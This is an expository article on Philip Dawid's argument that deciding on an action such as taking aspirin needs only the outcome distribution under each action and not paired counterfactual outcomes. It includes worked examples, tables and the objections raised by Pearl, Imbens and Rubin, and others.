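# Dawid's critique of potential outcomes: are counterfactuals needed for causal decisions?

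## Potential outcomes and the question Dawid raised

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as the effect of a drug on the length of an illness or of a year of college on earnings. Its best-known framework, potential outcomes, assigns each person one outcome for each treatment they could receive and defines a treatment's effect by comparing these outcomes. Only one of them ever happens. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) that someone deciding what to do does not need the others, and statisticians have disputed this ever since.

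In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, Vovk and Shafer (2023) describe Dawid as a leading contributor since the 1970s to the foundations of statistics, above all Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them with data.

Dawid's argument depends on distinguishing two questions, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes in *Comment*, a printed reply to Dawid. The first is "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" The person asking has not yet acted and wants to know what taking aspirin would do. Dawid calls this kind of problem "effects of causes". The second is "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Here the person has already taken the aspirin, knows the outcome, and wants to know whether the aspirin caused it. Dawid calls this "causes of effects".

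Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the same distinction with a real lawsuit, in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Before starting the drug, a patient they call Juanita might ask whether the risk of diabetes is a reason not to take it. At that point, she does not know whether she will develop the disease. If she has taken Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes, she might ask whether the drug caused it. Both events are now known, and only the connection between them is in doubt.

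### Two outcomes for one person

The idea that one case has several potential outcomes goes back to agricultural field trials. Jerzy Splawa-Neyman, in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, gave each plot of land a potential yield for every crop variety under trial, although each plot grows only one variety and so shows only one yield. The paper appeared in Polish in 1923 and in English translation only in 1990. The American statistician Donald Rubin extended the scheme in the 1970s. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the result "Rubin's model". Holland says that Rubin would trace the ideas back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, but considers Rubin's 1974 paper the first to apply them to the study of causation.

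X is the treatment, with X = 1 for aspirin and X = 0 for no aspirin, and Y is the outcome, such as how long the headache lasts. A *potential outcome* Y(x) is the value that Y is supposed to take for an individual if that individual receives treatment x. (Dawid usually calls this a "potential response".) With two treatments, each person has a pair of potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). Dawid and Musio stress that the framework takes both values to exist together, even before anyone applies a treatment.

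If the outcome is whether the headache has gone after an hour, there are four kinds of people. Imbens and Rubin (2015) list them in *Causality*, the opening chapter of their textbook: those whose headache goes only with aspirin, those whose headache stays either way, those whose headache goes either way, and those whose headache goes only without aspirin. The *individual treatment effect* is the difference Y(1) − Y(0) for one person. It is zero for people whose outcome would be the same with or without aspirin.

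Imbens and Rubin require an action behind each potential outcome. On their account, "She got a good job because she went to college" is a tolerable causal claim because she could have decided not to go, though it doesn't specify what she would have done instead, such as joining the army. "She has long hair because she is a girl" is not, because nobody has said what action would have made her a boy. Dawid also takes causal questions to be about what happens when someone intervenes.

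### Only one of the pair is ever seen

We can observe Y(1) but never Y(0) for a person who takes the aspirin, and the reverse holds for a person who doesn't. Holland called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. Nobody can observe both values on the same unit (a person, a plot, a machine), so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. In his example, a child in fourth grade spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and nobody can observe the test score the child would have had at the end of that year under the standard programme.

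Holland describes two ways around the problem. One, which he calls the scientific solution, assumes that conditions stay the same. People who flick a light switch believe they know what the room looks like with the switch on and with it off, which is reasonable as long as the light isn't flickering on its own. The assumption cannot strictly be tested, but science and daily life rely on similar ones. The solution works less well for headaches. Imbens and Rubin count the same person on two different days as two different units, because tonight's headache may be worse than last week's and the body's response to aspirin may have changed.

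The statistical solution gives up on the individual and asks about a population. The *average treatment effect* is the mean outcome under treatment minus the mean outcome without it. Because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over the population. On the left is an average of quantities that no one can observe. Each term on the right concerns a single treatment, so one group of people can supply information about E[Y(1)] and another group about E[Y(0)].

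In an invented example from Imbens and Rubin, four patients can each have surgery (X = 1) or a drug (X = 0), and the outcome is years of survival after treatment.

| Patient | Y(1), surgery | Y(0), drug | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Only an all-knowing observer could fill in the whole table. A real trial reveals one outcome per row, so the column of individual effects stays blank.

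Suppose the researchers randomly choose patients 1 and 4 for surgery, and both live seven years. Patients 2 and 3 get the drug and live six years and one year, a mean of 3.5. The estimated effect is 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 years, which is too high. The six possible ways to pick two patients out of four would give estimates of 1.5, −1, 3.5, 0.5, 5 and 2.5 years, and their mean is 2, the true average effect. The estimate from a single trial on four people can be far from the true effect, but the errors cancel over the possible draws and are usually small in a large trial. A larger trial does not reveal individual effects, however, so the researchers will never observe that patient 2 would live a year less with surgery than with the drug.

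Assigning treatments by lot matters. Imbens and Rubin imagine a doctor who somehow knows the table and gives each patient the better treatment, so that patients 1 and 3 have surgery while 2 and 4 take the drug. The surgical patients live six years on average and the others seven, so someone who simply compared the averages would conclude that surgery shortens life by a year. Of the six ways to give two of the four patients surgery, only this one produces a negative estimate. To draw causal conclusions from the outcomes, a researcher has to know or assume something about how patients came to get their treatments.

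### The assumptions behind the notation

Writing Y(1) for "the outcome if this person takes aspirin" already requires several assumptions. Rubin grouped some of them as the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, which has two parts.

One part of the assumption rules out interference between individuals, so a person's potential outcomes do not depend on the treatments other people get. Imbens and Rubin picture two headache sufferers in one room, where one will keep a headache unless the other takes an aspirin and stops complaining. Each person then has four potential outcomes instead of two, depending on who takes aspirin, and with n people each has 2ⁿ. Vaccines are the standard serious example, since a perfect vaccine does little for someone whose neighbours have all had it. Interference also spoiled some early AIDS trials, in which patients shared their pills in the hope of avoiding the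 placebo.

The other part rules out hidden versions of a treatment. If one tablet in the packet is fresh and another has lost its strength, "takes aspirin" covers two different treatments and Y(1) has no single value. Researchers can sometimes fix this by redefining the treatment, for instance as a tablet drawn at random from the packet, or by treating weak and strong tablets as separate treatments.

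A separate assumption, *consistency*, connects treatments that people choose with treatments that someone imposes. It says that a person who ends up with treatment x in the ordinary course of events has the same outcome, Y(x), that they would have had if an outside agent had set the treatment to x, written X←x. For example, someone who chooses to take aspirin has the same outcome they would have had if they had taken it on a doctor's orders. Consistency can fail because, as Imbens and Rubin note, a patient who has a choice of drug may go on to behave differently from a patient who has no choice. But a researcher who has only records of what people chose needs some assumption of this kind to draw conclusions about imposed treatments, and Dawid and Musio point out that consistency fills this role in the potential-outcomes framework.

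### Expected loss

Dawid's alternative comes from decision analysis and uses the idea of expected loss. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an outcome is for the person deciding. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, writes L(y) for the loss if the headache lasts y minutes. The person doesn't know beforehand how long it will last, so they weight each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. The total is the *expected loss* of the action.

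In a made-up example, a headache lasts either 30 or 120 minutes, and the loss is the number of minutes. With aspirin the short headache has probability 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 120 = 48. Without aspirin it has probability 0.4, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 120 = 84. Aspirin has the smaller expected loss, so it is the better choice under decision analysis. No headache in the example lasts 48 minutes; the expected loss is what the loss would average over many similar occasions. Losses depend on what matters to the person and need not be proportional to minutes. Someone with an exam in an hour might count a short headache as 0 and a long one as 100, which makes the expected losses 20 with aspirin and 60 without.

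### What Dawid claimed in 2000

Dawid wrote that "counterfactual arguments are unnecessary and potentially misleading" for inference about "the likely effects of applied causes". He used "counterfactuals" to mean outcomes that would have occurred had the world developed differently, for instance if the patient had received another treatment. This includes the potential outcomes in Rubin's model, since once a patient has received one treatment, the potential outcome under the other is counterfactual.

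A reader could accept either of Dawid's two charges against potential outcomes without accepting the other. By "unnecessary", he means that a person with a headache can decide whether to take aspirin without referring to the pair Y(1), Y(0). He also calls potential outcomes "potentially misleading" because people who do refer to the pair may reach conclusions that depend on assumptions no observation could check.

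Dawid's thesis covers only the effects of causes. He did not say that counterfactuals are meaningless, or that statisticians should never use them. On the second aspirin question, he said that properties of counterfactuals are relevant, though the answers may remain ambiguous even when no statistical uncertainty is left. He and Musio went further in 2021, writing that causes of effects cannot be analysed without counterfactuals.

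Dawid had called causal inference an important and neglected subject as early as 1979, and the paper does not attack it as such. *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, a set of lecture slides (Dawid, 2020), proposes rebranding causal inference as "assisted decision making" and places it within ordinary statistical decision theory. Dawid keeps the average treatment effect, which he defines as the difference between the expected outcomes under the two actions. He and Musio grant that this has essentially the same interpretation as the average in Rubin's model. The individual treatment effect has no counterpart in his approach.

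The paper appeared in June 2000 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, a major statistics journal, with seven comments. David Cox, Glenn Shafer, Larry Wasserman, Pearl and Rubin each wrote alone; George Casella wrote with S. Schwartz, and James Robins with Sander Greenland. Pearl ended his comment by predicting that the field of causality would reject Dawid's proposal. This prediction has held up fairly well for statistical practice. Replying to a commentator in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) wrote that he had been advocating his approach for over 20 years, with disappointingly little effect.

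## Choosing an action by comparing predicted outcomes

The headache sufferer, whose expected loss was 48 with aspirin and 84 without, used only two sets of probabilities, one for each choice. Dawid holds that decisions of this kind never need more. He makes this claim precise with a decision tree, a standard tool of decision analysis.

### The decision tree

The tree starts at a square decision node, where the person chooses an action. One branch leaves the square for each action, X←1 for taking aspirin and X←0 for not taking it. Each branch leads to a circular outcome node, where the person has no further control and the value of Y is still unknown. One branch leaves each circle for every possible value y of Y and ends with the loss L(y).

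The square represents X, which has no probability distribution because the person sets it, and the circles represent Y, which is random because the person cannot. At the circle for action x, the person needs a distribution for Y, written P_x. Dawid calls this distribution *hypothetical* because it rests on the hypothesis that the person takes action x. It expresses the person's uncertainty about Y, given everything they know before acting. Some of that uncertainty may concern future events, such as a neighbour making noise an hour after the person takes the tablet, so the length of the headache need not be determined in advance.

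To solve the tree, the person works back from the tips. At each circle they calculate the expected loss under P_x:

expected loss of X←x = E_x[L(Y)] = Σ L(y) P_x(y),

where E_x stands for the average under P_x and the sum runs over all values y. (For an outcome that varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) At the square they take the action with the smallest expected loss. Ten possible drugs would need ten distributions, and the rule would be the same.

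The loss can also depend on the action itself. In Dawid's example, a person decides whether to take an umbrella, and the loss is 1 for getting wet and 0 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 without the umbrella and 0 with it. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so P_1 and P_0 are the same, and the expected losses differ only because the loss depends on the action. Dawid doubts that this counts as a causal problem, and for causal problems he usually writes the loss as L(y) alone. L(y, x) is still useful in medicine, where a drug may be expensive or unpleasant to take. These drawbacks add to the loss on one branch and require no further distributions.

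### Aspirin on a logarithmic scale

In Dawid's worked example, the outcome is the logarithm of the time the headache takes to go away. A logarithm can be negative as well as positive, which suits the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. P_x is normal with mean μ1 if the person takes two aspirins and μ0 if not, and with the same variance σ² in both cases:

p(y | X←x) = (2πσ²)^(−1/2) exp(−(y − μ_x)² / 2σ²).

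Dawid leaves the means as symbols. Suppose that μ0 = log 60, μ1 = log 30 and σ = 0.5. Half of all headaches then last more than an hour without aspirin, and half last more than thirty minutes with it. Three people who mind headaches in different ways would calculate these expected losses:

| Loss | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the minutes | 3.40 | 4.09 |
| Minutes | 34 | 68 |
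| 1 if the headache lasts over an hour, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Dawid uses the first loss, whose expected value is μ_x, so aspirin is the right choice whenever μ1 is smaller than μ0. All three people choose aspirin. With equal variances, the aspirin distribution is the other one shifted towards shorter headaches, so anyone who prefers shorter headaches will make the same choice.

People can disagree about whether to take a drug when the variances differ. For example, headaches treated with a second drug might have a median duration of 50 minutes but σ = 1, which makes their duration much less predictable. The expected log duration is 3.91, which is better than doing nothing, but the expected duration is 82 minutes, which is worse, because a few very long headaches pull up the average. Someone who wants to minimize expected log duration would take the drug, while someone who wants to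 minimize expected minutes would refuse it, even though both are comparing the same two distributions.

For this reason, Dawid says that no single measure of "the effect of treatment" is the right one. A researcher could report μ1 − μ0, the difference in average minutes, or the ratio of average minutes (one half, with the numbers above). Each is a partial summary of how P_1 differs from P_0. Dawid mostly uses the difference of the means, E_1[Y] − E_0[Y], as his version of the average treatment effect. In his lecture slides, he stresses that this version involves one outcome with two possible distributions, whereas Rubin's involves two outcomes in the same person.

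### 49% against 21%

Dawid and Senn (2023) give a medical example in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, a response to proposals by Pearl and others for a new way of choosing treatments for individual patients. In the example, 49% of patients recover if treated and 21% recover if not. With Y = 1 for recovery, the probability of recovery is 0.49 under P_1 and 0.21 under P_0. If the loss is 0 for recovery and 1 otherwise, the expected loss is 0.51 with treatment and 0.79 without, so the doctor should treat. The expected losses are the same for every patient the doctor cannot distinguish from this one, so the doctor should treat them all.

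Treating everyone may look crude. Some patients would have recovered anyway, and about half won't recover even with the drug. But suppose the doctor treats only a fraction q of the patients, choosing them by lottery, by the day of the week or on a hunch. Nothing the doctor knows separates the patients, so the treated ones can be expected to recover at a rate of 49% and the others at 21%. The share who recover is

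0.49q + 0.21(1 − q) = 0.21 + 0.28q,

which is largest when q = 1. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor can expect 490 recoveries from treating all of them, 350 from treating half and 210 from treating none. Treating everyone therefore yields the most recoveries that any rule can achieve with this information.

Someone who knew both potential outcomes for every patient might do better, by withholding the drug from any patient who would recover only without it. No doctor has this knowledge when choosing. Better information of the ordinary kind can change the answer, though. Suppose a blood test showed that half the patients carry some marker, with these invented recovery rates:

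| Patients | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 18% | 32% |
| Non-carriers | 80% | 10% |
| Everyone | 49% | 21% |

The doctor should now treat only the non-carriers, and 56% of all patients will recover instead of 49%. This decision is personalised because it depends on whether the patient is a carrier. The doctor reaches it by solving one decision tree for carriers and another for non-carriers. Each tree uses P_1 and P_0 for its own group and doesn't require Y(1) and Y(0) for any individual.

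Battey and Edgar (2026), in *Treatment effect*, do not start from decisions, but they follow Peter McCullagh in also holding that a treatment acts on the probability distribution of the outcome, not on the outcome itself. They differ from Dawid over how to summarise the change. They want a quantity that stays the same from one person to the next, and they show that an average difference often does not.

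One of their examples is a treatment that multiplies everyone's odds of recovery by the same factor. Raising the chance of recovery from 21% to 49% multiplies the odds by about 3.6. The same factor would raise an 80% chance to 94%, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 28. The average gain in a trial therefore depends on who takes part, even if the drug changes everyone's odds in the same way. The 28-point gain from a trial may not apply to someone choosing a treatment, who needs P_1 and P_0 for their own case.

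### The argument in four premises

Dawid's reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A person choosing between actions judges each action by the outcomes that follow from it.
2. The loss depends only on the outcome that occurs, and perhaps on the action taken.
3. Before acting, the person's uncertainty about the outcome of each action x is a probability distribution, P_x.
4. Data can inform each of these distributions.

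The best action therefore depends on the loss and on the separate outcome distributions under the two actions, P_1 and P_0, but not on how the two outcomes are paired within an individual.

Premise 1 comes from Dawid's view of causes as things an agent can manipulate. He writes that anyone who seriously thinks about doing something wants to bring about some outcome, and that this aim guides the choice. He takes premise 3 for granted. The first three premises are enough to show that pairing is irrelevant to the choice, and premise 4 adds that people can find out what they need to know.

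To see why the pairing drops out, grant for the sake of argument that potential outcomes exist. They then have a joint distribution p(y1, y0), the probability that Y(1) = y1 and Y(0) = y0 in the same person. If the person takes aspirin, the outcome is Y(1) and the loss is L(Y(1)). The expected loss of X←1 is therefore

Σ_y1 Σ_y0 L(y1) p(y1, y0) = Σ_y1 L(y1) [Σ_y0 p(y1, y0)] = Σ_y1 L(y1) P_1(y1).

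The first step can move L(y1) outside the inner sum because L(y1) does not depend on y0. Summing the joint probabilities over y0 then leaves the marginal probability of y1. The same steps for X←0 give Σ_y0 L(y0) P_0(y0). Any two joint distributions with the same P_1 and P_0 therefore give the same expected losses and lead to the same choice. This also holds if the loss includes a term for the action, since the action is fixed along each branch.

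This derivation relies mainly on premise 2. If the loss depended on both outcomes, as L(y1, y0), we could not in general move it outside the inner sum, and the expected loss could still depend on the joint distribution.

Dawid makes the same point with the aspirin example. Suppose Y(1) and Y(0) have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ = 1, aspirin shortens every headache by the same proportion, one half with the numbers used above. If ρ = 0, the difference Y(1) − Y(0) varies around −0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and about one headache in six would last longer with aspirin than without. Although aspirin affects individuals very differently in these two cases, every expected loss in the aspirin table is the same, because neither P_1 nor P_0 depends on ρ. Dawid adds that data can never identify ρ.

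Something similar happens if the person does not know the means μ1 and μ0. A Bayesian would describe that uncertainty with a prior distribution π(μ1, μ0) and average over it. For aspirin, the prediction becomes

p₁*(y) = ∫∫ p₁(y | μ1) π(μ1, μ0) dμ1 dμ0 = ∫ p₁(y | μ1) π₁(μ1) dμ1,

where π₁ is the prior for μ1 alone. The person may believe that μ1 and μ0 go together, so that if headaches last long without aspirin they probably also last long with it. That belief makes no difference to the choice as long as the person has no data.

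Once data arrive, a relation between μ1 and μ0 can matter, because outcomes among people who went without aspirin then help the researcher estimate μ1 as well as μ0. Dawid accepts this, but notes that a researcher with enough treated people can estimate P_1 well from them alone. In either case, the person compares the updated P_1 with the updated P_0. A belief that connects two population averages is also much weaker than a belief about what would happen to one person under each treatment.

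In the simplest case, the person applies premise 4 by finding a large group of people like themselves, with similar headaches, who took aspirin, and using the average log duration in that group as μ1. The average in a similar group who took nothing gives μ0. Nobody has to belong to both groups, so it doesn't matter that each person's outcome under the other treatment is missing, which Holland called the fundamental problem. It is harder to justify the assumption that the people in these groups are like the person deciding, especially when they chose their own treatments.

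### Hypothetical and counterfactual

Dawid distinguishes hypotheticals from counterfactuals, a distinction he drew in a 2007 philosophical paper and explained again in his interview with Vovk and Shafer. A hypothetical supposes something that a person might still do, as in "If I take aspirin now, my headache will probably be gone in half an hour." A counterfactual supposes something that contradicts a known fact, as when someone who took aspirin an hour ago says, "If I had not taken it, I would still have a headache." Dawid does not regard the future as already determined, particularly where his own actions may affect it, so a supposition about what he might do next contradicts no fact.

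A hypothetical supposition can become counterfactual. At noon, with the tablets still on the table, taking them and leaving them are both hypothetical. The person can test a prediction about either option by choosing it, but can't test both on the same headache. By one o'clock the person has swallowed the tablets, so "suppose I don't take them" has become "suppose I hadn't taken them", which the person can no longer test.

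If P_1 gives a short headache a probability of 0.8, the person can test it by treating hundreds of headaches with aspirin and checking whether about 80% were short. One long headache would not refute it. The person can check P_0 in the same way against untreated headaches. But no number of records would show how long a particular treated headache would have lasted without aspirin. This distinction fits Dawid's general view of statistics. He told Vovk and Shafer that he learned from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti to concentrate on things people can observe, and he asked what the point was of inferences that nobody could ever find to be right or wrong.

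Many statisticians call the distribution of Y(0) a "counterfactual distribution", or say that they are "estimating the counterfactual". Dawid accepts that the distribution of Y(x) is the same as his P_x, but he objects to the name because the distribution is for use on a new case, and a supposition about a new case doesn't contradict any known fact. In the medical example, the 21% is the chance that the next patient, whose treatment is still undecided, will recover if left untreated. An example of a counterfactual is what would have happened without the drug to a trial patient who received it.

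Dawid gave Vovk and Shafer the example of a conference called "Counterfactual prediction". He said it was about using data to predict what would happen if someone acted, which he calls hypothetical. He complained that even philosophers rarely distinguish hypotheticals from counterfactuals. The dispute is partly about terminology, since a doctor who calls the 21% counterfactual will still treat the patient. But the term is harmful if it leads people to think they must know what would have happened to past patients under another treatment before they can decide. Dawid thinks that question is irrelevant to a future patient.

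Hypothetical reasoning also requires an assumption. The data come from people who have taken aspirin, while P_1 describes the uncertainty of a person who is only supposing that they take it. Dawid assumes that this uncertainty is the same as it would be if the person had taken the tablets, provided they would learn nothing else new by doing so. He calls this assumption *temporal coherence* and describes the difficulty as a small philosophical problem on which he sees no serious dissent.

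Pearl has said that Dawid treats causal inference as an exercise in prediction rather than intervention. Dawid answered that this is "both right and wrong", because he wants to predict the result of a hypothetical future intervention.

### Which premise each objection attacks

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The most direct objection is to premise 2, that the loss depends only on the outcome that occurs and perhaps on the action. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider losses that also depend on the outcomes other actions would have produced. A judge, for example, may think it worse to detain someone who would have committed no crime if released than to detain someone who would have committed one.

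Philosophers disagree about what kind of probability P_x in premise 3 should be. Dawid treats it as the conditional distribution of Y given that the person chooses x. Some decision theorists instead want the probability of the conditional statement "if I were to do x, y would follow". If they are right, a theory of choice must include counterfactual conditionals even for a person who cares only about the actual outcome.

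Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, objects to premise 4. He argues that researchers cannot learn about P_x from data unless they already know something about causes. Records showing that two things occur together do not show which influences the other, so researchers must supply that from knowledge of the subject, for example, that roosters do not cause the sunrise. Pearl thinks that people hold such knowledge as a picture of what influences what, and that Dawid's approach depends on it although Dawid claims to do without it. Dawid replied that of course researchers must use judgement to check their assumptions. He and Pearl agree that data are not enough, but disagree about how to write down what has to be added. This disagreement does not bring back the pair of potential outcomes, and Pearl accepts that Dawid's approach is a coherent framework for questions about interventions.

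Two other objections concern how much the conclusion covers, not the premises. Pearl argues that by giving up counterfactuals Dawid also gives up questions about causes of effects, and with them personalised decision making in Pearl's sense. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on*, a response to Dawid's work on foundations, points out that many studies aim to establish a scientifically interesting relationship, not to help anyone decide. Such studies may affect policy or medical practice only indirectly, after many similar ones have accumulated. Shpitser is right about much research, but a scientist with no decision to make can still ask how P_1 differs from P_0, as Battey and Edgar do.

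## What the pairing of potential outcomes adds, and why data cannot reveal it

In the aspirin example, the correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) did not affect any expected loss. It matters for other questions, such as how many headaches aspirin prolongs. That number depends on how the values of Y(1) and Y(0) are paired, and we can never observe both for the same headache.

Imbens and Rubin's example of four patients shows how much the pairing can change. In a large population with equal numbers of people like each patient, half would live seven years with surgery and half would live five. With the drug, half would live one year, a quarter six and a quarter eight. The table keeps these proportions but rearranges the pairs.

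| Pairs Y(1), Y(0) | Mean difference | Mean ratio Y(1)/Y(0) | Share who do better with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1; 5, 6; 5, 1; 7, 8 (original) | 2 | 3.4 | half |
| 7, 8; 7, 6; 5, 1; 5, 1 | 2 | 3.0 | a quarter |
| 7, 1; 7, 1; 5, 6; 5, 8 | 2 | 3.9 | half |

A large randomised trial would give the same results in all three populations, because we observe only Y(1) for surgical patients and only Y(0) for drug patients. The mean difference is two years in every row. The mean ratio and the share who do better with the drug change from row to row, so the trial cannot determine them.

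### A correlation that no experiment can estimate

The same thing happens with the normal distributions of the aspirin example, where Y is the logarithm of the headache's length. Let Y(1) and Y(0) have means μ1 and μ0, the same variance σ², and correlation ρ. Their covariance is then ρσ², and the variance of the individual effect is

Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The variance is zero if ρ = 1 and 4σ² if ρ = −1. With the numbers used earlier (medians of 30 minutes with aspirin and 60 without, and σ = 0.5), the possibilities look like this:

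| ρ | Standard deviation of the individual effect | Headaches that aspirin prolongs | Mean ratio of minutes with aspirin to minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 8% | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 16% | 0.64 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 24% | 0.82 |

An experiment can't distinguish between these rows because the probability of its data doesn't depend on the correlation ρ. That probability is a product of factors, p₁(y) for each treated person and p₀(y) for each untreated person, and ρ appears in none of them. A trial with a million people gives excellent estimates of μ1, μ0 and σ, but no estimate of ρ. A Bayesian whose initial beliefs about ρ were independent of the other three quantities would finish the trial with the same beliefs about ρ.

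The mean difference, μ1 − μ0, does not depend on ρ, but the mean ratio does. The logarithm of the ratio of minutes is the individual effect, which has mean μ1 − μ0 and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the mean ratio is exp(μ1 − μ0 + σ²(1 − ρ)). With σ = 1 instead of 0.5, this would be 0.5 for ρ = 1 and 3.7 for ρ = −1, so one researcher could report that aspirin halves the length of a headache on average, and another, with identical data, that it nearly quadruples it. In his slides, Dawid uses the mean ratio as his standard example of a question that cannot be answered from data. The ratio of the two means is a different quantity, which researchers can estimate from any trial.

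Suppose a person took aspirin for a headache that then lasted an hour, and wants to know what the aspirin did. Dawid gives the expected individual effect after an outcome y under aspirin as (1 − ρ)y + ρμ1 − μ0. The headache's estimated length without aspirin is two hours if ρ = 1, one hour if ρ = 0 and half an hour if ρ = −1. So depending on ρ, the estimate is that aspirin halved the headache's length, left it unchanged or doubled it.

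Dawid calls conclusions that depend only on P_1 and P_0 "sheep" and conclusions that also depend on the pairing "goats". He thinks goats are dangerous because they are easy to produce. A researcher who writes down a complete model, with a value of ρ or an assumption that implies one, can calculate the variance of the individual effects as easily as the mean. Nothing in the calculation shows that another model, equally compatible with any possible trial, would give a different variance.

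### Limits when the outcome is yes or no

Data can put limits on the pairing even though they don't determine it. In the medical example, 49% of patients recover if treated and 21% if untreated. Let a be the probability that a patient would recover either way. The other three probabilities follow by subtraction:

- recovers only if treated (treatment benefits): 0.49 − a
- recovers only if untreated (treatment harms): 0.21 − a
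- does not recover either way: 1 − 0.49 − 0.21 + a = 0.30 + a

Probabilities cannot be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.21. The probability of benefit is therefore between 0.28 and 0.49, and the probability of harm between 0 and 0.21. Dawid and Senn set out the same table, with its one free number, in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. For 1,000 patients, the two extremes and the case where Y(1) and Y(0) are independent are:

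| Patients who would recover | Least harm | Independent | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 210 | 103 | 0 |
| Only if treated | 280 | 387 | 490 |
| Only if untreated | 0 | 107 | 210 |
| Neither way | 510 | 403 | 300 |

In each column, benefit minus harm is 280 patients, which is the average treatment effect. A doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible needs only that difference. Someone who thinks that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one would also want to know which column is right.

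Information about the patients can tighten the limits. In the invented blood test example from earlier, carriers recover at 18% with treatment and 32% without, and non-carriers at 80% and 10%. Treatment must harm at least 14% of carriers, since their recovery rate falls by that much, but it need not harm any non-carrier. Carriers are half the patients, so the drug harms at least 7% of all patients and, by the same reasoning, benefits at least 35%. The upper limits stay at 21% and 49%. Within a group, the lower and upper limits are equal only if the recovery rate under one of the treatments is 0 or 100%. If nobody survives a disease untreated, for example, treatment cannot kill anyone who would have survived without it.

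### When everyone has the same effect

*Treatment-unit additivity* is the assumption that a treatment changes every individual's outcome by the same amount, so that Y(1) − Y(0) is constant. This assumption determines how the potential outcomes are paired. In the normal example, it amounts to ρ = 1.

Researchers can assume additivity without noticing. The aspirin model is commonly written as Y = μ_X + E, where E is a normally distributed error. If the equation only describes the two distributions P_1 and P_0, it adds nothing to what a trial can show. But many people also read it as a mechanism, in which nature fixes E, the person chooses X, and E would have been the same under the other choice. On that reading, aspirin has the same effect, μ_1 − μ_0, on every headache. Dawid compares this with a model that has separate errors, E_1 and E_0, for the two treatments, with any correlation between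 them. Both models lead to the same P_1 and P_0.

Additivity is attractive partly because it lets people use trials whose participants are unlike them. Suppose a trial excluded anyone with severe headaches, and a person with severe headaches wants to know whether to take aspirin. If the effect is the same for everybody, the trial's estimate applies to this person too. Dawid gets the same result from a weaker assumption, that the person's mean log duration is higher than the trial's by the same amount γ with or without aspirin. Then γ cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, and the person's average effect equals the trial's. If the trial's medians were 30 and 60 minutes, for instance, this person's might be 45 and 90. This assumption doesn't involve how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired within one headache, and a second trial in people with severe headaches could test it.

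Data can refute additivity, the assumption that a treatment adds the same amount to every outcome, so Dawid went a little too far when he called it arbitrary and unfalsifiable. Under additivity, P_1 must have the same shape as P_0 and differ only by a shift. The drug described earlier made headaches less predictable, with σ = 1 instead of 0.5, so its effect on log duration can't be the same for everyone. But no trial can confirm additivity, because two distributions of the same shape are compatible with it and also with every lower value of ρ.

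### Neyman's null hypothesis in a Latin square

Additivity was the central issue in a 1935 argument between Neyman (the Splawa-Neyman of the 1923 paper) and R. A. Fisher about the *Latin square*, a layout for field trials. For example, five fertilisers might go on a five-by-five grid of plots, with each fertiliser appearing once in every row and column. Differences in the soil from one side of the field to the other then affect all the fertilisers alike. Researchers analysed the yields with the F-test, which compares the variation between the fertilisers' averages with the variation left over among the plots.

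Neyman's null hypothesis was that every fertiliser would have the same average potential yield over all the plots in the experiment. Individual plots could still respond differently, as long as the differences averaged out. He found that the F-test was sound for this hypothesis in a simple randomised experiment, but that in a Latin square it was sound only under additivity, which means that the effect is the same on every plot. Without additivity, the variation in effects between plots contributes to both of the quantities that the F-test compares, and in a Latin square it may contribute to them unequally. With additivity, the hypothesis becomes much stronger, because an average effect of zero then means that no plot responds at all.

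Fisher rejected Neyman's hypothesis as the wrong way to express "no differences between the treatments". Dawid agrees and objects that, on Neyman's analysis, the validity of a standard test depends on an assumption that has no observable consequences when the distributions of yields have the same shape. He also points out that Neyman's hypothesis depends on which plots are in the experiment, since effects that cancel over these 25 plots may not cancel over the next 25. This makes it of little use to a farmer choosing a fertiliser for another field. Dawid's version is that all the yields come from one distribution, whichever fertiliser the plot received, and the F-test can check that without pairing potential outcomes.

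Fisher's own view of potential outcomes is less clear. Textbooks often attribute to him the "sharp null", the hypothesis that Y(1) = Y(0) for every unit. Battey and Edgar, following the statistician R. A. Bailey, call that label a misnomer, because Fisher worked with additivity on a suitable scale. Dawid finds no clear commitment to potential outcomes in Fisher's remarks. Cox (2004), however, described Rubin's representation of causal effects as similar to Fisher's.

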